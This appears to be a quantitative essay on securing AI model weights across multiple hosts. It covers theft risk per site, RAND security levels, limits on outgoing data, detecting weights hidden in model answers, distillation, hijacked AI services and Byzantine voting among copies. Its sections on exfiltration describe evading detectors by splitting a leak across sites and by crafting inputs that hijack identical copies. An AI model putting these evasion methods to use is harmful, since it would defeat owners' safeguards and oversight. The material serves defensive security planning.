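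| Kinds of software at four sites | Chance of theft from at least one site | Chance of hijacking every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.000016% |

Adding a second kind of software doubles the risk of theft but divides the risk of total hijacking by fifty. Going from two kinds to four nearly doubles the risk of theft again, to remove a danger that was already small. An owner whose running copies hold real authority therefore has good reason to use two kinds, and much less reason to use four. If the copies can only answer questions, theft may be the greater worry, and one carefully tested kind could be better. Different software doesn't remove flaws in the model itself, since every copy has the same weights.

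The figure of 0.04 per cent is probably too optimistic, because it relies on independence. Littlewood and Strigini give an equation for the chance that two defences, A and B, both fail against the next attack. The equation comes from earlier research on diversity. They apply it to systems that detect intrusions, but it holds for any pair of defences:

P(both fail) = Q_A·Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average chances that defences A and B fail. θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing against a particular attack. The covariance of θ_A and θ_B measures how much the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is zero if the defences are independent and negative if each is strong where the other is weak, which is even better.

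To see how large the covariance can be, suppose the owner will face one attacker this year. There is a 90 per cent chance that it will be a criminal group with a 1 per cent chance of opening either kind of software, and a 10 per cent chance that it will be a state agency with an 11 per cent chance. The average for each kind is still 2 per cent. But the chance that the attacker can open both is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.11² = 0.0013

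or 0.13 per cent, more than three times the independent figure. The flaws themselves have nothing to do with each other in this example. The dependence comes entirely from the skill of the attacker.

Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with real software, programs written separately for the same task had strongly correlated failures. In some experiments, two programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that combined several versions were much more reliable on average than a single version. Downer adds that separate teams with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs. Two suppliers of AI serving software might also build on the same open-source library, so an owner should check what the products contain before treating them as independent.

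### When adding protection makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that this could backfire. His *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines how efforts to improve nuclear security can increase the risks they are meant to reduce.

In his aircraft example, from the extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy all the other engines, for example by starting a fire. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire. In Downer's milder version, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures destroys the aircraft. The table gives the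 chance of disaster under both assumptions, using Downer's deliberately high failure rate throughout and assuming one working engine is enough to fly.

| Engines | Disaster if 10% of failures destroy the aircraft | Disaster if 40% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 15.1% |

Two engines are best in both cases, and with Sagan's 40 per cent, three are more dangerous than one. Boeing made a similar calculation with realistic figures and concluded that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with more. An AI owner deciding how many copies to keep faces much the same calculation, with theft in place of an engine fire. A theft or a fire can start at any one unit and do its damage even if the others are working well.

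With guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider. Terrorists might recruit any new guard, and one who helps them can defeat the precautions of all the rest. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates managers who respond to any shortfall in security by hiring more guards. The capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, so each round of hiring raises both the number of guards and the chance that any one of them is an infiltrator. Security improves at first, then declines before it reaches the desired level, and the managers respond by hiring even more. Because the simulation is built on Sagan's assumptions, it can show that they lead to this result but not that it has happened at any real site. It also suggests expanding supervision along with the guard force as a remedy.

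Sagan's second mechanism is *social shirking*, in which people take less care because they expect others to make up for it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests that this helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people took part in its reviews. The staff at one of five AI sites might neglect to test their stored copy because four others exist. If the staff at all five sites neglected this test, the owner might discover after an attack that the surviving copy could not be loaded.

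The third mechanism is *overcompensation*, in which people take greater risks because they believe a backup will protect them. Sagan's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to the extracts in Farnam Street, managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal behind the first. The cold had stiffened both seals. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation did not make security backfire by itself, but it did leave the system more vulnerable to an insider. An AI owner could make the same mistake by moving a running copy to a less secure site because other copies exist. Those copies are a backup if the moved copy is destroyed, but they don't protect it from theft.

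Norman adds that conscientious workers bypass security measures that stop them from working, such as by propping open a locked door. Dispersing copies gives engineers many occasions to do this, since they have to update and repair the copies at distant sites, often in a hurry.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), MIT researcher Geoff Forden applied Sagan's argument to dispersal. He considered a claim, which he strongly doubted, that Pakistan might keep a second, secret nuclear arsenal outside its normal depots. In a crisis, air and missile bases would have to admit an unfamiliar force that said it was bringing weapons, and extremists could pose as that force to get near the weapons already there. Guards at the secret depot would not recognise the technicians who came to assemble the weapons. An AI owner that sent engineers and keys to a reserve site during a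 war would have the same problem, because staff there would have to let strangers in when checking their identity was hardest.

Sagan's article drew several replies. Yellman argued that it overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, took up the same question, and by Ghaffarzadegan's summary, his answer depends on what raises or lowers each guard's effectiveness. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that George Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy at all, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. That objection has less force for AI copies, because one complete set of weights can replace all the others. But each host has its own administrators and technicians, and Sagan's warning about insiders applies to them as much as to guards.

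## How much does each additional host add to the risk of theft?

An adversary who recruits one of the developer's own engineers may never need to attack a host. Routes like this exist however many sites the owner uses, while others open up again at every new site. Let c₀ be the chance of theft by a route that doesn't depend on the number of hosts, and let c now be the chance of theft through one particular host. If the routes are independent, the chance that an adversary steals the weights at least once is

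1 − (1 − c₀)(1 − c)ⁿ

A shared software flaw that opens every site at once is one part of c₀. The table keeps c at 2 per cent and varies c₀, and all the values are illustrative.

| Hosts | c₀ = 0 | c₀ = 10% | c₀ = 50% | c₀ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 11.8% | 51.0% | 90.2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 13.6% | 52.0% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 17.0% | 53.9% | 90.8% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 23.4% | 57.5% | 91.5% |

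A new host adds (1 − c₀)·c·(1 − c)ⁿ to the chance of theft, so it adds less when c₀ is large. Going from one host to four adds 5.8 percentage points if c₀ is zero, 2.9 points if it is 50 per cent and 0.6 points if it is 90 per cent.

Only a large c₀ changes the best number of copies. With d = 0.3 and C = D, four copies are best if c₀ is zero, and a fifth is worth adding only if c₀ exceeds 69 per cent. If C = 5D, a third copy is worth adding once c₀ exceeds 34 per cent. At that level, however, the expected loss from theft is greater than the loss of the whole system, so the owner would do better to delete the weights before anyone takes them.

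### Which risks grow with the number of hosts

Most later work on weight security uses the framework from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported uses that are not public. RAND doesn't sort the vectors by whether each additional host gives attackers another opportunity to use them, but an owner can sort most of them this way.

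| Source of risk | Counts once, however many hosts | Counts again at each host |
|---|---|---|
| People | Developer's staff with access to the weights | Local administrators, guards and technicians |
| Credentials | Central keys and emergency access | Local accounts and passwords |
| Configuration | An error in a template that every site uses | A local mistake or exception |
| Suppliers | Makers of software that every site runs | Building, cooling and maintenance contractors |
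| Network | The public interface, through which outsiders can imitate the model | Each site's outgoing connections |
| Buildings | The developer's offices | Doors, cables and machines at each site |

RAND lists seven attack vectors that involve physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. It cites a 2007 press report of masked thieves storming a data centre in Chicago, and notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The owner has to guard against these attacks separately in every building.

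Configuration mistakes can expose data without anyone breaking in. More than 11 per cent of some 20,000 publicly recorded data breaches in the United States involved an organisation disclosing information by accident. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, enough to hold several large models, through an access token that gave more permissions than intended. Even classified networks that are supposed to be isolated from the internet are accidentally connected to it, about 300 times a year according to one of RAND's experts.

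Contractors can also give thieves a way in. The thieves who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning company that had access to Target's network. Every data centre needs cooling, and an owner who spreads copies across several sites may have a different cooling contractor at each one.

RAND also treats additional, less secure copies as a separate attack vector. Its examples include backups at Uber that attackers reached through a poorly protected test environment, and a stolen laptop holding the personal data of 17.5 million American veterans and military personnel. An AI owner may have more copies of this kind than it realises. Thiergart says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expects them to move increasingly to data centres. An owner who overlooks these copies and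 counts only its official sites will underestimate n.

The weakest host can add more risk than all the others combined. If four sites each have a 0.5 per cent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 2.0 per cent. Adding a fifth site with a 10 per cent chance raises it to 11.8 per cent, and no amount of extra spending on the first four could bring that below 10 per cent.

The risks in the middle column of the table can be just as serious. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk. Several described "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or legal departments bypass the usual controls in an emergency or to comply with the law. Someone who stole one of these people's credentials might be able to reach every copy.

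c₀ may not stay fixed as the owner adds hosts. Ten sites need more updates, more keys and more emergency visits than two, and the owner may respond by giving central access to more people. An owner can limit this by setting a maximum number of people with such access before it opens another site.

### RAND's advice on copies

RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable group of attackers. The requirements for storing copies become stricter at each level.

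| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main advice on storing weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt them and keep them mainly in cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Keep them only on servers, centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and prevent or search for stray copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Keep them in a few centrally managed locations and approve each new copy individually |
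| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the storage and limit its output rate in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep all copies not in production use on a completely isolated network |

At SL3, the owner should keep weights in "a small number of centrally managed locations". RAND doesn't say how small. It allows separate copies for training, research and serving users, and further copies for legitimate reasons such as setting up a new data centre. Several people must approve each new copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

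"Centrally managed" describes who controls the copies, so they can still be thousands of kilometres apart as long as one authority knows and has approved each location. But if war kills the executives who must approve new copies, or leaves them unreachable, the surviving sites can't lawfully replace lost copies unless the owner has named deputies beforehand.

### What another host costs to secure

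RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) specifies 262 controls for the third level, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for organisations to introduce gradually over six to 12 months.

An owner wouldn't have to repeat all 262 controls at every site. The 2024 benchmark for the same level gives an idea of how the work divides. Some of its measures belong to a building:

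- at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines;
- frequent searches for intruders, for example every hour;
- thorough searches for unauthorised devices, for example every month;
- machines that store weights and run no less secure applications.

Other measures are mostly central. The owner can write and review the software that gives staff limited access to the weights, train employees and draw up the approval process once for the whole organisation. Some measures fall in between, such as penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. Testers can examine the common software once but must try the doors at each site.

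Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of the 262 controls have to be set up separately at each site. One site would then need 262 controls, and four would need 502. Each additional host would add nearly a third of the work of the first, and that work would continue for as long as the host held a copy. For example, searching a building every hour means 8,760 searches a year.

RAND's higher levels also set stricter requirements for people and equipment, and at SL4 an owner may have to change how it builds data centres. An owner aiming for the higher levels can therefore afford fewer sites. Owners also need to do this work early at sites they hold in reserve for wartime. An organisation that already meets SL3 should need less than the six to 12 months that RAND allows for the whole programme, but it would still have to vet local staff and fit out the building.

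### Why serving users opens more exits

An owner that only wanted its system to survive could store copies in a few isolated vaults. But users need running copies that are always online, and RAND notes that this limits how far an owner can isolate them. Serving users from nearby takes several running copies, and some customers want to run the model in their own data centres. Each of these sites needs an outgoing connection, which a thief can try to use to steal the weights.

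Sites that serve users and sites that only store a copy should therefore have different values of c. With five serving sites at 2 per cent each, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6 per cent, ignoring c₀. If two of the five instead only store a copy on an isolated network, with an illustrative 0.2 per cent chance of theft each, the total falls to 6.3 per cent, but only three of the five copies are ready to run.

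### How limits on outgoing data slow a thief

A model's users receive text, which takes up far less space than the weights. An owner can therefore limit how much data leaves a site, so that a thief inside needs months or years to copy out all the weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up two terabytes and the owner lets one gigabyte a day leave each site. One gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words of plain English text, but a thief who used one site's entire allowance every day would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy out the full file.

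A thief may not need the full file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in four bits, and that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in some designs. It advises owners to assume the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size. In this example, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take 200 days to steal from one site.

If the thief has access to several sites, each can leak a different part.

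| Sites leaking different parts | Time to remove 2 terabytes | Time to remove 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 days | 200 days |
| 4 | 500 days | 50 days |
| 10 | 200 days | 20 days |

The owner can prevent this by setting one limit for all its sites together. If four sites share one gigabyte a day, the thief again needs 200 days to take the useful part, but each site can send only a quarter as much text to its users. A limit on each server would be far too weak. If a site had 10,000 servers and each could send one gigabyte a day, the thief could take 200 gigabytes in about half an hour.

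Splitting the theft between sites makes it faster but may not make it harder to detect. Suppose monitoring has a 1 per cent chance each day of detecting a leak at a given site. One site leaking for 200 days has a 13 per cent chance of escaping detection. Four sites leaking for 50 days have the same chance, because there are still 200 daily opportunities to detect the theft. But the owner has much less time to act on an alarm. If it takes a month to confirm a leak, a 50-day theft may be over before anyone cuts the connection. An alarm at one site should therefore restrict outgoing data at all of them until the owner knows how far the intruder has got.

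For researchers who need flexible access to the weights, RAND suggests limiting total output per year to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. One server might send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND gives as about 100 bits per second but is actually nearly 900. At 400 kilobytes an hour, removing 200 gigabytes would take 57 years. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 such accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could remove 200 gigabytes in four months, so the owner needs a limit on the total as well as on each account.

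A public service can't operate at 400 kilobytes an hour, about 67,000 words. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm normal work. They may have had different uses in mind, because a limit that a research group would barely notice could shut down a service with millions of customers.

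### Checking the traffic itself

The owner of a busy service can check the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who already controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Data centres that serve users often handle hundreds of gigabytes a day, which gives the attacker plenty of traffic to hide the weights in. According to the paper, simple filters for odd-looking text are easy to evade.

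The proposed defence uses a second server, isolated from the first, that holds the same model. This server repeats the computation behind an answer with the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) and checks whether the model would have chosen each piece of text. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the model can process finished text in parallel. The check can't be exact, since tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change an answer. Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much of this variation is legitimate, which also shows how much room it leaves for hidden data.

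They tested the method on four open-weight models with between three and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. For a one-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, removing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (The paper writes "Gb", which normally means gigabits, but its figures work only with gigabytes.)

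False alarms could be a problem. The paper gives the false-positive rate as less than 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. If the rate applies to each answer, a service that checks a million answers a day would get up to 10,000 false alarms a day at the higher figure and about 100 at the lower.

Rinberg and colleagues don't claim to stop every theft. They say that with any detector in place, a thief can either move quickly and risk being caught, or move slowly and perhaps end up with an outdated model. Their method covers only data hidden in the model's answers. It doesn't help if someone carries out a disk or uses another connection, or if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The second server must also stay secure, and because it holds another copy of the weights, the owner must include it in n. An owner with ten serving sites would need the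 check at every site, and if all ten were compromised and leaked different parts of the weights, the 200 days would shrink to 20.

### Imitation through the public interface

An adversary can gain some of a model's abilities without compromising any host. In *distillation*, the adversary sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The warning is one government's accusation against a rival country's companies.

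Moving a model from one data centre to ten doesn't change the answers its public interface gives, so the risk of distillation belongs with c₀. Distillation gives the adversary an imitation, which may be worse than the original. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. He had not seen conclusive proof that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it did, R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects that some attackers will still want the actual weights.

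An owner can account for imitation by assigning it a smaller loss than theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 90 per cent chance of imitating the model successfully, and that the imitation would do 60 per cent of the harm that the stolen weights would do. If the imitation succeeds, stealing the weights as well adds only the remaining 40 per cent. On average, the harm from another host falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46 per cent of what it would be without imitation. A military system that never answers outsiders doesn't face the risk of imitation, so each additional host would matter more to its owner than to a company with a public chatbot.

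Public interfaces can also leak parts of the weights. RAND cites researchers who extracted one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary access. Its experts' opinions on extracting a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Brundage regards such leaks as a technical problem that better interfaces can solve.

A competitor may also steal the ideas behind a model and build its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 attack vectors for this kind of theft. Its top recommendation is that owners divide this knowledge between people and teams. An engineer can memorise an idea but not a terabyte of weights, so closing a few remote data centres would make little difference to the risk of ideas being stolen.

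### The public record

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. RAND's count of one certain leak and perhaps a second doesn't necessarily contradict this, since someone who received the weights legitimately can leak them. The September 2026 warning was about imitation rather than stolen weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also treats theft of the most capable models' weights by malicious actors as a possibility rather than something that has happened.

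This record offers owners little reassurance. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. A company that discovers a theft also has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

The record can rule out little. Suppose ten developers had each held valuable weights for three years with no publicly known theft. If every theft became public, that record would still be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an annual risk of up to about 10 per cent per developer. If only one theft in four became public, the figure would be about 38 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but better ones would not produce a precise estimate, because the record is short and some thefts may be hidden. The record also can't separate c₀ from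 c, because that would require knowing how each thief got in.

### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

Brundage calls someone a "security doomer" if they believe that AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers this view reasonable. Attackers have many ways in, and states spend heavily. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars. RAND adds that a state can reuse tools it has already developed, so attacking one more host may cost it much less than attacking the first.

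Companies also have reasons to spend too little on security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo points out that a foreign adversary can hide a way into a company's systems for use in wartime without hurting the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. He criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is designed to stop criminals and insiders but not better-resourced attackers.

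Brundage nevertheless thinks that owners can protect weights, though not all of a company's other secrets. Weights are large, almost nobody needs to read them directly, and an owner can control what passes through a data centre's cables. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet commerce. Some of those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while the public relies on them every day. The comparison is imperfect because a key is tiny and can stay inside one device, while a large model has to run across many chips. He therefore wants more investment in hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use.

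RAND's experts were split as well. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has set out a first draft of a data-centre standard for that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that owners could build today with proven technology. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Because the design limits connectivity, keeps the software fixed and restricts physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. The design is still on paper and has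 not been tested against a state attacker, but its restrictions would be much less of a problem for an owner of reserve copies than for a company with millions of users.

The number of hosts still matters on the pessimists' view. A capable state is more likely to succeed by central routes, but also at each host. Suppose, again for illustration, that c₀ is 60 per cent and c is 10 per cent for a state, while both are 1 per cent for a criminal group.

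| Attacker | Chance of theft with one host | Chance of theft with four hosts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 2.0% | 4.9% | 2.9 points |
| State | 64.0% | 73.8% | 9.8 points |

The three extra hosts add more risk from the state than from the criminals, although the state would probably have stolen the weights anyway. The added risk would be small only if c₀ were close to 100 per cent. At 95 per cent, for example, it would be 1.2 percentage points. An owner who is certain that a particular state will get the weights can ignore that state when choosing the number of hosts, but still has to consider criminals, terrorists and less capable governments, for whom a badly guarded extra site may be the easiest way in.

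## Do more running copies make hijacking easier or harder?

More running copies make hijacking easier if any copy can act alone, because an adversary needs to hijack only one and each new copy is another chance to do so. If an action requires several copies to agree, extra copies can make hijacking harder.

For the electricity company whose running copies can open circuit breakers, c is now the chance that an adversary hijacks a given copy, leaving theft aside. If c is 2 per cent, an illustrative value, and the copies are independent, an adversary has a 7.8 per cent chance of hijacking at least one of four copies and a 13.2 per cent chance with seven. If each breaker moves only when two copies send it the same order, the adversary needs to hijack at least two, and the chance of that is 0.23 per cent with four copies and 0.79 per cent with seven. The chance still rises with the number of copies,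 so an owner that adds copies also has to require more of them to agree on an action.

The equipment that carries out the order has to count the copies' votes itself, much as locks on some nuclear weapons block their use without a code. If a breaker acts on an order from any single copy, a hijacker who controls one copy can ignore what the others have agreed. An intruder who takes over the breaker's controller doesn't need to hijack any copies.

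Voting takes time, so an owner will probably want it only for some actions. A copy could answer questions and make small, reversible adjustments alone, but it would need agreement from other copies before cutting off a city.

### Attacks on exposed AI services

Criminals already search the internet for running models to use. In 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen access keys or probing for exposed configuration files. One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an attack tool, which would have had the model try to break into other systems, taking up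 to 100,000 steps without human approval.

These figures count attempts on an exposed service, so they don't measure how often attackers succeed in hijacking guarded ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy never ran the attackers' tools. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec's report doesn't include the number of attackers who sent the requests or the number of real victims the tool compromised. An owner therefore can't calculate c from the 127,000 requests.

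Many of these attackers also want free computing rather than the owner's authority. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) describes decoys that kept receiving the question in its title. Stevens interprets this as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit. A copy that controls breakers would interest a different and probably more capable attacker, who would have less reason to attract attention.

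The scans do show what can happen to a carelessly set up site. Earlier in 2026, the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). About half could carry out automated actions as well as generate text. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and engineers rushing to open a reserve site during a war could easily leave such a setting unchanged.

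Requiring copies to agree helps a great deal when one site is poorly protected. Suppose three sites each have a 2 per cent chance of being hijacked and a fourth, left open by mistake, has a 90 per cent chance. If any copy can act alone, the adversary has a 91 per cent chance of being able to act. If an action needs two copies to agree, the chance is 5.3 per cent.

### Why three copies can't outvote one liar

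A system needs four copies to outvote one that is hijacked, but only three if the failed copy merely goes silent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises the standard results: a system needs 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f that crash, but 3f + 1 to tolerate f that may behave maliciously. The second number is higher because a hijacked copy can send different messages to different copies.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, explained this with generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but he or any of them may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. A system that can meet both conditions despite traitors has *Byzantine fault tolerance*.

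With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can make this impossible. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him the order was "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. He has to obey the commander, who may be loyal. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey an order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

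A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what he heard and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, each loyal lieutenant has two truthful reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants end up with the same set of reports and so reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues proved that, in general, tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants.

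Among AI copies, the commander is whichever machine is supplying information, such as a copy reporting its sensor readings. The table gives the chances for independent copies with c = 0.02.

| Running copies | Hijacked copies tolerated | Chance that at least one is hijacked | Chance of exceeding the tolerated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 7.8% | 0.23% |
| 7 | 2 | 13.2% | 0.03% |
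| 10 | 3 | 18.3% | 0.003% |

Going from four copies to seven makes an adversary more likely to hijack at least one, but almost nine times less likely to hijack enough of them to defeat the vote. If more copies are hijacked than the system can tolerate, the guarantee no longer holds and the remaining copies might disagree or stop, but the hijacker doesn't automatically gain control.

Signatures can reduce the number of copies needed. Lamport and colleagues showed that if nobody can forge a signed message, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because a lieutenant can prove what the commander told him. But their method must detect missing messages, so it needs a known limit on how long a message can take. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov point out that an attacker can break such a limit by delaying non-faulty machines, which is generally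 easier than taking them over. Their method doesn't rely on timing to keep its decisions correct, but it tolerates at most (n − 1)/3 faulty machines out of n. An owner that expects jammed or damaged networks should plan on 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f faulty ones.

Even perfect agreement among copies doesn't make their information correct. If one radar falsely reports an attack, the protocol ensures only that every non-faulty copy receives the same false report. A system that may act on a warning therefore needs several independent sensors as well as several copies.

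### What a strike does to the vote

Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system that uses several computing sites in case a nuclear attack destroys some of them. But a destroyed copy can't vote, and in their basic method a broken link between two copies counts as a failure, just as a broken copy does.

Four copies that must reach Byzantine agreement can tolerate one failure in total, so at least three must survive and stay connected. If each copy has an illustrative 30 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that too few survive is 34.8 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single copy authorised to act alone. The owner of a second-strike force who added three copies and required Byzantine agreement would therefore make the force slightly less likely to respond.

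Adding more copies doesn't necessarily help. With seven copies, five must survive, and the chance of failure is 35.3 per cent. If each copy had a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, going from four copies to seven would halve the chance of failure, from 5.2 to 2.6 per cent. If each had a 60 per cent chance, the same change would raise the chance of failure from 82 to 90 per cent. The system tolerates the loss of almost a third of its copies, so a larger group is safer only when the enemy is likely to destroy a smaller share than that.

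An adversary who controls one of the seven copies before the strike can raise the chance of failure from 35 to 58 per cent just by withholding that copy's vote, because five of the other six must then survive.

The owner can require fewer matching orders before the equipment acts. The next table compares the possible thresholds for seven copies, with c = 0.02 and d = 0.3. It treats hijacking and destruction separately and assumes surviving copies can reach the equipment.

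| Matching orders required | Chance that an adversary hijacks enough copies | Chance that too few survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.79% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.0005% | 12.6% |
| 5 | Less than 0.00001% | 35.3% |

A single copy has a 2 per cent chance of being hijacked and a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed. With seven copies and two or three matching orders required, both risks are lower. More running copies can therefore reduce both risks, provided the owner requires enough votes to stop a lone hijacker but few enough for the force to survive.

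Requiring only a few votes is also dangerous, because copies that lose contact with one another could order conflicting actions. Suppose a strike splits a network of seven copies into groups of four and three. If an action needs two votes, each group could order a different one, whereas neither group can act if it needs five. Requiring five votes prevents conflicting decisions because any two groups of five share at least three copies, and with no more than two hijacked, at least one of those three is sound. A low requirement suits a single action that the owner has fixed in advance, such as one planned retaliation, much better than a choice among several.

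The owner could also lower the requirement automatically when copies go silent. That would restore the force's ability to act after a strike, but an adversary holding two hijacked copies could then jam the other five and wait for the requirement to drop to two.

### Theft and identical models

Voting does nothing against theft, because each site has a complete copy of the file whether or not that copy may act alone. If each running site also has a 2 per cent chance of theft, going from four copies to seven raises the chance of at least one theft by 5.4 percentage points and lowers the chance of a defeated vote by only 0.21 points. Leaving survival aside, the three extra copies would be worthwhile only if a defeated vote were at least 26 times as harmful as a theft. For going from one copy to four to be worthwhile, a defeated vote would need to be only about 3.3 times as harmful.

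Theft can also undermine the vote. A thief with the weights can test millions of inputs in private until one makes the model give the order the thief wants. If every voting copy has the same weights and receives that input, they may all vote for the order, and the equipment will receive a unanimous vote.

The tables leave out the possibility that one input could hijack every copy. Suppose half of the 2 per cent chance of hijacking comes from such an input, and the other half remains independent. The chance of exceeding the tolerated number is then 1.06 per cent with four copies and 1.00 per cent with seven, so adding copies barely helps when they share a weakness.

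Castro and Liskov recognised the problem for ordinary software. A 2015 blog post on their work, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, quotes them as saying that for machines to fail independently under malicious attack, each must run a different implementation of the service. For AI, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that voters from one model family may share biases and vulnerabilities even with different instructions. It recommends estimating how often particular voters fail together rather than just counting voters.

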